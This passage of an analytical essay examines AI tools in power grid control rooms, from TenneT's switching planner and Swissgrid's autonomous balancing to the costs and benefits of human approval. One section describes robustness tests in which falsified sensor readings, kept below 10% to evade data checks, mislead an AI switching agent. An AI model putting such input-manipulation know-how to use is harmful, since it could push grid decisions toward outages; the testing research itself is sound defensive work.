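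The tool searches for a remedy inside the substations, where lines meet at metal bars called busbars. Opening the switch that joins two busbars sends current along different routes. The tool allows at most three of these switches to be open at once. If each substation had one such switch and ten ways of dividing its lines, this limit would reduce the possible arrangements from about 2.4 billion to about 88,000. The tool estimates the flows for each arrangement throughout the day using DC power flow, a simplification that assumes near-normal voltage.

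It then discards arrangements that overload a line and favours those that stay safe for many hours. It combines the rest into full-day plans that specify which arrangement to use when, and rates each plan by a weighted sum of its scores on several objectives, such as low line loading and little switching.

Suppose one plan leaves the busiest line at 98% of its limit with no switching, while another brings it down to 85% with two switches. Each percentage point of loading counts as one point and each switch as five, and the plan with the lower weighted total is better. If loading has a weight of 0.8 and switching 0.2, the plans score 78.4 and 70, so the second is better. If the weights are reversed, they score 19.6 and 25, so the first is better. The program tries many random sets of weights, so it finds good plans for operators with different priorities.

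Finally, it selects 20 to 30 plans that differ from one another, and TenneT's regular simulation software checks them in detail. A dashboard shows the operator how heavily each plan would load the lines each hour and how much switching it needs. The operator, who may know something that was not in the forecast, then picks a plan or leaves all the busbar switches closed, which operators prefer when it is safe.

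Operators have less opportunity to compare options when decisions are closer to real time. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) gives the example of an operator who starts monitoring at 7:00 with two forecast problems. One could occur at 9:00 and has three possible remedies. The other could occur at 8:30 and has only one, which the operator must carry out beforehand. The operator has only a couple of minutes to accept or reject that remedy, and must decide which problem to deal with first while the cost and safety of each remedy are still uncertain.

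### What TenneT measured

Viebahn and colleagues found that simple switching can reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. They also report that the tool's plans were significantly better than the ones operators often consider. In one example, switching two substations in the morning removed nearly all of the day's overloads. They do not report how often operators followed the tool or how much redispatch it saved, and they leave a comparison across many congested days to a later publication. The trial therefore shows that the software can find better plans, but not how much operators gain from having them.

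TenneT first put a reduced version of the program into service. The search for new plans took too long to run every day, and a set of unfamiliar plans each evening could have overwhelmed the operators, who need to understand a plan thoroughly before they apply it. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist, which the software tests against the new forecast each day. The search runs separately on past days, and TenneT adds new plans to the list about once a month, after operators have helped to evaluate them.

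Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include one of GridOptions' developers, classify the tool as "AI-assisted full human control" because a person carries out every action. They describe two further modes, one in which both the person and the AI can act and another in which the AI controls whole tasks. They would explore these only after GridOptions has proved sufficiently reliable, robust and explainable. The tool still needs a way to measure how uncertain its results are. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a Delft thesis from October 2025, describes it as still in assistance mode.

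### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

Much of the research behind such tools grew out of competitions that RTE, the French transmission system operator, has organised since 2019. Contestants built programs, mostly trained through trial and error (reinforcement learning), to run a simulated grid in five-minute steps. A program could switch lines, rearrange substations and, in later editions, change power plants' output. It failed a scenario if the grid collapsed, and its score also depended on operating costs.

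The grid in the 2022 competition had 118 substations, 186 lines, 62 generators, 91 loads and 7 storage units. Each line end, generator, load and storage unit could connect to either of two busbars. That gives 2 × 186 + 62 + 91 + 7 = 532 two-way choices, or 2⁵³² possible arrangements, far too many for any computer to check. The AlphaZero program that won the competition searches only promising arrangements. In its developers' own tests, it reduced the average amount of redispatch by 60%.

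The winning programs acted alone, but the organisers did not intend to replace operators. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020) explains that the aim was to build tools that would work with operators and suggest actions they might not have considered. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) adapts a program trained for fully autonomous control to show operators a ranked list of actions and wait for their approval. The stated reason is "to preserve human control and accountability".

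The simulated grids were much simpler than real ones. The simulations calculated steady power flows, so they could not reproduce the fast oscillations and cascading voltage problems that can precede a blackout. Switches always worked, and nobody had to consult a neighbouring company or repair crew. Viebahn and colleagues had to deal with complications that academic systems often neglect, such as busbar failures, but they still planned to exclude switches that staff cannot operate remotely.

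Since then, developers have moved from simulated grids to real ones. Britain's system operator, NESO, reviewed the available software and interviewed vendors and other grid operators for *Network Topology Optimisation*, but it found no tool that could handle thermal limits, voltage and stability automatically, accurately and at scale. Most were still in test environments or gave limited support in control rooms. NESO considers DC power flow adequate for thermal limits, the most current a line can carry without overheating. Programs that also calculate voltage, which rose out of control in the Iberian blackout, are still too slow for use during the day.

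### What control rooms use now

Forecasting is already a routine use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for the regional reliability body Texas RE, lists load forecasting, drone inspection and vegetation monitoring among AI's operational uses. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, publishes its load forecasts beside the actual load, so its staff can see any error the same day.

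Two small models that Dziho built for teaching show why some predictions are easier to rely on than others. The first predicted electricity demand in Texas with an average error of 480 megawatts, compared with peak demand of 70,000 to 85,000. Operators can hold power plants in reserve to cover such errors. The second looked for places on a test grid where voltage was at risk. It was right 84% of the time but missed 5 of the 21 places at risk, and an operator who relied on it would not have known to check those 5.

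Grid operators have also considered AI for live decisions. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) says AI systems can give operators real-time recommendations. PJM, which runs the largest US grid by customers served, was more cautious. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight" and lists five needs companies must address to deploy it successfully.

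Language models in control rooms mainly explain information. EPRI (2026), a research institute that works with electricity companies, offers an application called aLLarMa that lets staff ask in plain English which alarms came from one substation or which keep switching on and off. The 2026 version has also begun to suggest basic actions. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and says this design eliminates invented answers. The design may well prevent the model from inventing an alarm, but a suggested action could still be wrong even when every alarm is real. NREL, a US national laboratory, has developed a comparable assistant called eGridGPT.

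AI agents have more freedom in grid studies than in control rooms, because engineers run the studies on a computer and a mistake does not immediately affect the grid. EPRI's Raphson assistant creates agents that set up simulations, fix basic problems and write reports. EPRI is designing it for grid models with up to 150,000 buses. An engineer approves the scope and reviews the results.

RTE has built a similar link between language models and its own simulation software. Picault and Goubet (2026) report in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* that an agent completed a multi-step study of single failures, in tests that included full-size RTE grids. They have not yet measured its accuracy systematically. In their design, a person approves the plan and any critical action.

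Such studies can still affect decisions that nobody approves individually. EPRI describes a Raphson agent for protection engineers that would check whether relays work together and would update their settings. Once an engineer accepted those settings, the relays would act on them automatically. AI could therefore help decide when a line disconnects long before it is allowed to operate the line itself.

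### The Swiss autopilot

Switzerland is the clearest example of AI doing more than advising a control room. Swissgrid, the national grid operator, uses the Optimizer to activate control energy, the extra generation or reduced consumption that keeps supply and demand in balance. The Optimizer predicts how much the grid will soon need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them without approval. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* reports that the automated version went into live operation between January and May 2025.

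Swissgrid's tool for activating control energy began as advisory, and operators doubted that they needed it. One objection was that they had been doing this work for decades and saw no reason a machine should "suddenly be able to do it better." They rarely used the tool, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to increase use of the tool, and the teams then agreed to try full automation.

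The operators' scepticism did not prevent delegation. Making the tool advisory had added to the problem, because operators had extra work reading and entering its recommendations during busy shifts. They now check the results regularly and keep an overview of the grid.

Steiner's account comes from Swissgrid's own blog. It gives no figures for errors or savings and leaves unclear how much of the Optimizer relies on machine learning rather than ordinary optimisation. It still shows that a grid company can let software it describes as AI commit money and change power flows in real time while its operators remain responsible.

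Balancing is easier to delegate than switching because mistakes are easier to correct and evidence accumulates faster. If the Optimizer buys slightly too much energy, other reserves can correct the imbalance, and automatic generation control was already making similar adjustments. A wrong switch can overload the next line before anyone reacts. A balancing tool that made one decision every 15 minutes would make about 35,000 a year and reach 60,000 in less than two years, while a switching tool that acted ten times a day would take more than 16 years. Consecutive balancing decisions would be similar, so the real advantage is smaller, but operators would still see many more results.

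### Testing AI with false measurements

A switching tool must also work when its information is wrong. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) proposes testing this by changing the measurements that reach the AI while leaving the simulated grid unchanged. Any difference in the AI's choices then comes from the false data.

One test imitates ordinary equipment faults, which last 30 minutes on average. A fifth of the faults set a reading to zero, and the rest make it too high or too low by a random factor. Two other tests imitate a hacker who changes readings by up to 10%. In one, the hacker looks for the most misleading change at every step, and in the other, the hacker learns when an attack would do the most damage.

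The researchers count how often the AI changes its recommendation and calculate how similar the new one is to the original. Suppose it first recommends two changes at substation A. After an attack, it recommends one of those changes and another at substation B. The two recommendations score 0.5 for shared changes and 0.75 for shared substations, for an average of 0.625, where 1 means identical. Other measures include how long the grid survives and how quickly the AI's performance recovers.

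The tests also measure the effect on the grid, because a changed recommendation is not always a worse one. The EU's AI Act requires robustness but does not specify how to measure it, so companies can use the tests to check for it. But the tests run in simulation, and a tool that passes them could still fail under an attack nobody had thought of.

Human approval may offer little protection against this kind of failure. Tjhay and colleagues chose the 10% limit because earlier research found that the grid's usual data checks could not detect smaller changes. An operator who saw the same false readings might approve the same bad action. A separate set of sensors would be more useful than having an operator review the same readings.

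### Who may switch a line or cut power

In North America, NERC requires companies to staff real-time control positions with system operators it has certified. A transmission operator's staff can switch lines and order local utilities to cut customers' power when the grid is in danger. A balancing authority, which matches supply and demand in its area, can also order power cuts. A reliability coordinator watches a wider region and can instruct both.

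NERC defines a system operator as an individual and an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel, so software cannot hold an operator's certificate or issue an operating instruction itself. These rules leave the authority to decide with people but do not require them to approve every action. Automatic generation control and remedial action schemes, for example, act without individual approvals under the same rules.

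A reliability coordinator has to review a remedial action scheme before it enters service. If the scheme is fixed, engineers can show the coordinator each condition and the response to it. They cannot do this for a learned tool that may choose any of thousands of arrangements, so the review favours fixed schemes.

European rules have a similar effect. According to *Real-time Curative Actions for Power Systems via Online Feedback Optimization* (2022), operators may allow a temporary overload after a failure if they have defined a remedy beforehand. The paper proposes a controller that would instead calculate the remedy after the failure, and tests it on a case inspired by the 2003 blackout in Switzerland and Italy. To use it, a company might have to persuade its regulator that a tested method of finding remedies is as good as a remedy chosen in advance.

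NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in 2024, but its white papers, unlike its reliability standards, do not bind grid companies. In March 2026, Dziho advised fitting AI into the existing reliability and cybersecurity rules. Dziho calls AI a tool and "not a replacement for engineers or operators", and Texas RE rates it as a moderate risk. In September 2026, New York ordered its utilities to report their use of AI. Reporting could reveal more systems like the Swiss one if utilities must say which of their tools act alone, but it does not settle who should approve an action.

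The EU's AI Act already influences design at at least one grid company, RTE, although its duties for high-risk grid tools do not apply until December 2027. Picault and Goubet cite the Act as a reason to build human oversight into RTE's agents. They also recommend that a person approve critical actions, which the Act's oversight duty does not require.

### Keeping AI away from the switches

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, published voluntary joint advice on AI in industrial control systems. Their *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It urges caution with any AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. It advises companies that use such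 AI to set safety limits, add points where a person can intervene, and be ready to return to a system without AI.

The agencies also recommend sending data out of the control system without giving the AI a permanent connection back into it. An advisory tool can easily work this way, because it can receive a copy of the measurements and show its recommendation on a separate screen, leaving the operator to enter the command. A hacker who took over the tool could mislead the operator but could not open a switch. A tool that acts by itself needs a connection to the switching equipment, which a hacker could also use.

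Data security concerns give companies a real reason to keep AI advisory, but companies can overcome them. Swissgrid connected its Optimizer to live operations. A company could also place a simple program between the AI and the switches to block any command that isn't on an approved list. Concern about confidential data is even easier to address, since a company can run the model on its own computers. EPRI designed aLLarMa to work on a laptop without an internet connection.

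### Which barrier matters most?

Lack of proof is the best-supported reason for keeping switching tools advisory. NESO found no tool that handles all the relevant limits, and the group behind GridOptions wants evidence of reliability before considering more autonomy for the tool. Both want such tools to succeed, so they are unlikely to exaggerate the technical problems. The Swiss case also supports this explanation, because the first task delegated there produces frequent results and usually allows errors to be corrected.

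Responsibility also matters, though its effect is harder to measure. The developers who turned an autonomous program into an adviser cited accountability as a reason, and the security agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety". But Swissgrid's operators remain responsible for balancing without approving each activation. A company could likewise automate switching and hold its operators or managers responsible for the limits they set. Developers may also cite accountability because it sounds more respectable than saying their program is not ready.

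Operators' attitudes seem to have more effect on whether they use a tool than on whether a company can automate it. Viebahn and colleagues warn that staff who are used to software that finds problems may not trust software that proposes solutions, so they involved operators throughout development. The Nordic operators surveyed in 2026 had similar doubts about tools but saw automation as essential. Some caution is also part of the job. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) lists a reluctance to simplify and deference to expertise among the habits that help organisations stay reliable.

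So far these barriers have mostly occurred together, and a company that refuses to automate switching could be acting on any of them. Shadow operation would help to separate them. Suppose a tool ran beside operators for several years, on grids with different problems, and consistently proposed safer and cheaper actions than they took. The company's next decision would show what had been holding it back:

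| What happens after good shadow results | Most likely barrier |
|---|---|
| The company lets the tool act within limits | Lack of proof |
| The company refuses until a regulator agrees not to blame staff for the tool's errors | Responsibility |
| The company refuses until engineers isolate the tool from other networks | Data security |
| The company allows it, but operators keep switching it off | Operators' attitudes |

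The results would have to include emergencies, or at least realistic simulations of them. Otherwise a company that still refused could reasonably call the proof incomplete.

TenneT could run a smaller test much sooner, because its operators have already studied the plans on the GridOptions shortlist. It could let the software switch between those plans when the detailed simulation shows that both the new arrangement and the switch to it are safe. Nobody would have to trust a newly generated plan, so lack of proof would be a weaker reason to refuse automatic switching. If operators still had to approve each switch after a long and successful trial, responsibility, security or habit would explain that better than lack of proof.

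## Does human approval reduce losses?

The five explanations differ on why AI should stay advisory, but under all of them a person approves each action before it takes effect. Human approval reduces losses only if the person prevents more harm by stopping the AI's mistakes than they cause by rejecting good advice and delaying action.

### When approval pays

Approval reduces the expected loss if:

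*p* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *w* × *G* + *D*

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. The table gives invented figures for a switching tool.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of the AI's proposals that are bad | 1 in 1,000 |
| *c* | Share of bad proposals that the reviewer catches | 50% |
| *L* | Loss if a bad proposal takes effect | €1,000,000 |
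| *w* | Share of good proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects | 5% |
| *G* | Saving lost with each wrong rejection | €5,000 |
| *D* | Cost of delay and the reviewer's time, per proposal | €100 |

Approval prevents €500 of losses per proposal and costs about €350, so it is worth having. It would still cover its cost if the operator caught only 35% of the bad proposals.

If the developer halves the tool's error rate and nothing else changes, approval prevents only €250 in losses per proposal, which is less than it costs. The operator would have to catch 70% of the bad proposals for approval to break even. If only one proposal in 3,000 were bad, even an operator who caught every one would cost more than they saved.

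A reviewer also has to be better than chance at spotting bad proposals. Rejecting 5% of proposals at random removes, on average, 5% of the tool's net benefit. That helps only if the tool does more harm than good, and then the company should switch it off.

The grower in the earlier vineyard example has an easier task, because he or she usually has hours or days to decide whether to spray. Missed infections cost the grower an average of €192 per hectare each season, and skipped sprays save €240. If the grower overrules the tool in a quarter of the seasons in which it would fail and a tenth of those in which it would succeed, this prevents €48 of losses and gives up €24 of savings. Approval therefore saves money if the extra checking costs less than €24 per hectare.

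### What happens when people review an AI's answers

Few studies measure *c* and *w* separately, but many compare people and AI working together with each working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a grid operator does with a proposed switch.

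The results use Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination did considerably worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people (g = −0.54), but did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46).

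Vaccaro and colleagues cite one team's experiments in which an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, and people who saw the AI's answer scored 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than an AI at a task are also worse at recognising when it is wrong.

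Human review can lower accuracy and still reduce losses, because some mistakes are more harmful than others and these experiments usually count them all equally. In the hotel task, review raised mistakes from 27 to 31 in every 100. If people corrected five of the AI's mistakes and added nine of their own, review would still have reduced losses as long as each corrected mistake would have caused more than 1.8 times as much loss as each new one. A grid operator who rejects many good switches to stop one blackout might score badly in such an experiment but still be worth employing.

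Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked small samples of the work. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers).

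Newer models have therefore not removed the problem. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models weaker than today's. The analysis found that human involvement did the most harm in tasks where the AI outperformed people, and there will be more of these tasks as models improve. Results were better where people and the AI handled different parts of the work, although the analysis cannot show that this division was the cause.

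Seeing the AI's answer can also weaken the reviewer's own judgement. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong.

Other reviewers may notice a problem and still let it pass. The EDPS describes a 2025 JRC study that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

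### Reviewers who almost always agree

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has attacked his partner or former partner will attack her again. When a woman reports an attack, an officer fills in a questionnaire with her and marks each warning sign as present or absent. VioGén adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, and the level determines how much protection the police give her. The officer can raise the level before it takes effect.

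In 95% of cases, officers reportedly kept the risk level VioGén assigned. The EDPS attributes this figure to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), but Eticas took it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona and had no access to VioGén's own data. The figure therefore describes police practice more than a decade ago, before a major revision of the questionnaire in 2019.

Eticas also reports that officers could not lower the level. An officer who thought it was too high had to keep it, and this would count as agreement in the statistics.

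Even an accurate and current figure would not show whether officers were exercising judgement. Suppose the software makes a simple yes-or-no decision in 1,000 cases and is wrong in 50 of them:

| What the reviewer does | Agreement with the software | Software mistakes caught | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 50 |
| Rejects exactly the 50 mistakes | 95% | 50 | 0 |
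| Rejects 50 cases at random | 95% | 2 or 3 | About 95 |

Of two reviewers with the same agreement rate, one can therefore leave no mistakes and the other nearly twice as many as the software made alone. Telling them apart requires knowing which cases each reviewer rejected and what happened afterwards.

The software's accuracy does not settle the question either. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a study by VioGén's developers, which found that the software scores a case that led to further violence higher than one that did not between 66% and 80% of the time. VioGén clearly makes mistakes, but an officer who knows only the questionnaire answers has no good reason to change the result, so agreeing every time could be sensible.

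Some evidence suggests that human approval can become routine. Eticas cites a report that officers relied on the scores more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. The extra work would not have made the scores more accurate, so officers probably relied on them more because they had less time to question them.

Reviewers may also agree with an algorithm because their managers want them to. In Poland, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support, and employment advisers could override it. According to the EDPS, the advisers had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

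Of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker, 14 had a low or unspecified risk level, according to a leaked document that AlgorithmWatch describes. VioGén's head says that about one woman in 10,000 is killed after making a report. Because these deaths are so rare, nobody can tell from these cases alone whether more attentive officers would have recognised the danger.

An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting mistakes. Airport security software does this by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans, then telling screeners whether they spotted them. A grid company could add dangerous proposals to simulator sessions. If its operators caught 60 out of 100, their true catch rate for such proposals would probably be between 50% and 70%. Real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the company should also record every rejection and its outcome.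 For decisions that are not urgent, EDPS also suggests having reviewers write down their own answer before they see the software's.

### What experts know and the software does not

A reviewer can be less accurate than the software and still improve the result. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) illustrates this with a simulation in which the outcome depends on two quantities. The algorithm has precise data on only one of them, while the expert knows only whether each is positive or negative. The expert's predictions are worse overall, but they contain information the algorithm cannot obtain.

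The paper's statistical test for such information pairs cases that look almost identical to the algorithm and swaps the expert's predictions within each pair. If the swaps usually make the predictions worse, the expert must have known something that distinguished the paired cases. A grower might know, for example, that fog lingers in one corner of the vineyard, where the mildew tool has no weather station.

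The person who approves a decision may lack information that someone else has. *Improving police risk assessment of domestic violence* (Dowling, Wolbers and colleagues, 2023) found that victims' own judgements helped an Australian police tool identify repeat violence more accurately, though it advises some caution in using those judgements. In such a case, adding a question to the assessment form could help more than adding an approval step.

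Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, looked for expert knowledge of this kind in grid data. They trained a program to decide whether a disturbance came from a power plant disconnecting or from something else. The program gave a confidence score with each answer and was correct about 85% of the time. *Want Better AI?* (2023), a PNNL press release, reports that experts who had studied the program's mistakes could predict behaviour that its confidence scores could not.

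The laboratory's earlier pilot gives weaker support. *Method for Generating Expert Derived Confidence Scores* (Fallon, Yin and Anderson, 2022) used a single expert, who had trained control-room operators. He first studied 62 disturbances, knowing whether the program had classified each one correctly. He then estimated, without that information, how likely the program was to classify each of another 62 correctly.

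The expert's estimates did not predict the program's mistakes (p = 0.29), but the program's own scores did (p = 0.002). Averaging the two gave a stronger statistical result than the program's scores alone (p < 0.001). Averaging the program's scores with a novice's estimates did not, which suggests that the expert's knowledge of the grid mattered. However, the 62 disturbances included only 14 mistakes, and p-values measure the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the improvement. The press release describes the same number of disturbances and the same 85% accuracy, so its bolder claim may be based on much the same data.

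The expert's notes may be more useful than his scores. He saw that the program did poorly on certain signals. It had correctly classified only 7 of 12 disturbances with harmonic distortion (an irregularity in the shape of the current's wave) and 3 of 5 with a large spike. A company could use patterns like these to decide which of an AI's answers a person should check. The expert needed about three hours to score the 62 disturbances, which is far too slow for checking every event on a live grid.

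### When there is no time to ask

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how little time an operator may have. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives this official sequence:

| Time | Event | Seconds since the first loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants in Granada stop supplying 355 megawatts | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz stop supplying 727 megawatts | 19 |
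| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces stop supplying 928 megawatts | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | 24 |

Nobody could have read, checked and approved a proposal in 24 seconds. An approval that comes too late has the same effect as a rejection, so *w* in the formula rises to 100% and the reviewer blocks every good action.

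Spain's grid operators lower high voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which absorb the reactive power that pushes voltage up. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. Operators could not connect the rest in time because switching each one manually took too long.

For actions this fast, people have to give their approval in advance by setting the conditions under which equipment may act. Spain and Portugal had done this, and relays automatically disconnected blocks of customers as frequency fell. But the plan's designers had prepared for a shortage of power, and this was the first blackout of its kind to begin with excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers does not correct excessive voltage and can worsen it.

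Limits set in advance can also contribute to a blackout. Power plants disconnect automatically to prevent damage when voltage gets too high. ENTSO-E found that many of the plants' protection settings violated requirements or did not suit the grid. Each disconnection raised the voltage further and caused others. A person had presumably approved these settings at some point, but settings need to be rechecked as the grid changes.

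Operators had time for slower decisions earlier in the day, because voltage began to vary significantly at 10:30, two hours before the collapse. An AI that recommended connecting more reactors during those two hours could have waited for an operator's approval, though operators also had to disconnect some reactors when voltage fell during the day's oscillations. The same grid may therefore need human approval for slower decisions and automatic action in the final seconds.

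### Alternatives to approving every action

A company can also approve some actions and automate the rest. Suppose the switching tool from the first example makes 10,000 proposals. Nine in ten are easy to reverse, and a mistake in one of these costs €20,000. The rest are hard to reverse, and a mistake costs €10 million. Mistakes are equally common in both groups, so the average mistake still costs about €1 million. The table compares four arrangements with letting the tool act unchecked.

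| Arrangement | Reviews needed | Net reduction in losses |
|---|---|---|
| One operator approves every action | 10,000 | €1.6 million |
| One operator approves only actions that are hard to reverse | 1,000 | €4.7 million |
| A fixed limit forbids actions that are hard to reverse | 0 | €5.0 million |
| Two operators must both approve actions that are hard to reverse | 2,000 | €6.8 million |

An operator who reviews every proposal spends most of the time on ones that can do little harm, and wrongly rejects many of them. Reviewing only the hard-to-reverse actions nearly triples the benefit. It also allows ten times as much time for each review, which should raise the catch rate, although the table does not include this effect.

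The fixed limit does slightly better than one operator because, among hard-to-reverse actions, the tool's mistakes cost more in total than its good proposals save. If the tool's error rate halved, the limit would save almost nothing, while one operator would still save about €2.2 million. A company could begin with a strict limit and replace it with operator approval once the tool had a better record.

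If two operators each catch half of the bad proposals and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch three-quarters. According to the EDPS, judging without knowing each other's answer reduces the bias that a first judgement can introduce. But the second review will add little if both operators rely on the same faulty measurement.

The selective arrangements depend on knowing which actions are hard to reverse. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* advises companies to judge a decision by how difficult it is to undo, not by how routine it looks. EDPS (2026) similarly recommends more formal and robust oversight where the risk is high and allows lighter checks where it is low. On a grid, the same switching action can be harmless at night and dangerous on a hot afternoon when the lines are heavily loaded. The company would have to sort proposals by grid conditions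 as well as by type of action, and a sorting mistake could let a dangerous action through without review.

Reviewing actions afterwards is cheaper still, but the damage may already have happened. It suits actions such as buying slightly too much balancing energy, where a single mistake costs little and the main danger is repeating it. A random check of 5% of the tool's 10,000 actions would have only a 40% chance of including at least one of its ten mistakes. EDPS therefore suggests checking more often where the risk is high or the software's answer is uncertain.

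Reviewers can find an obvious failure, such as the mildew loss at Buzet in 2022, without a random sample. That review came too late to save the year's grapes, but it led to a new rainfall rule that corrected the advice for every vineyard that used the protocol afterwards.
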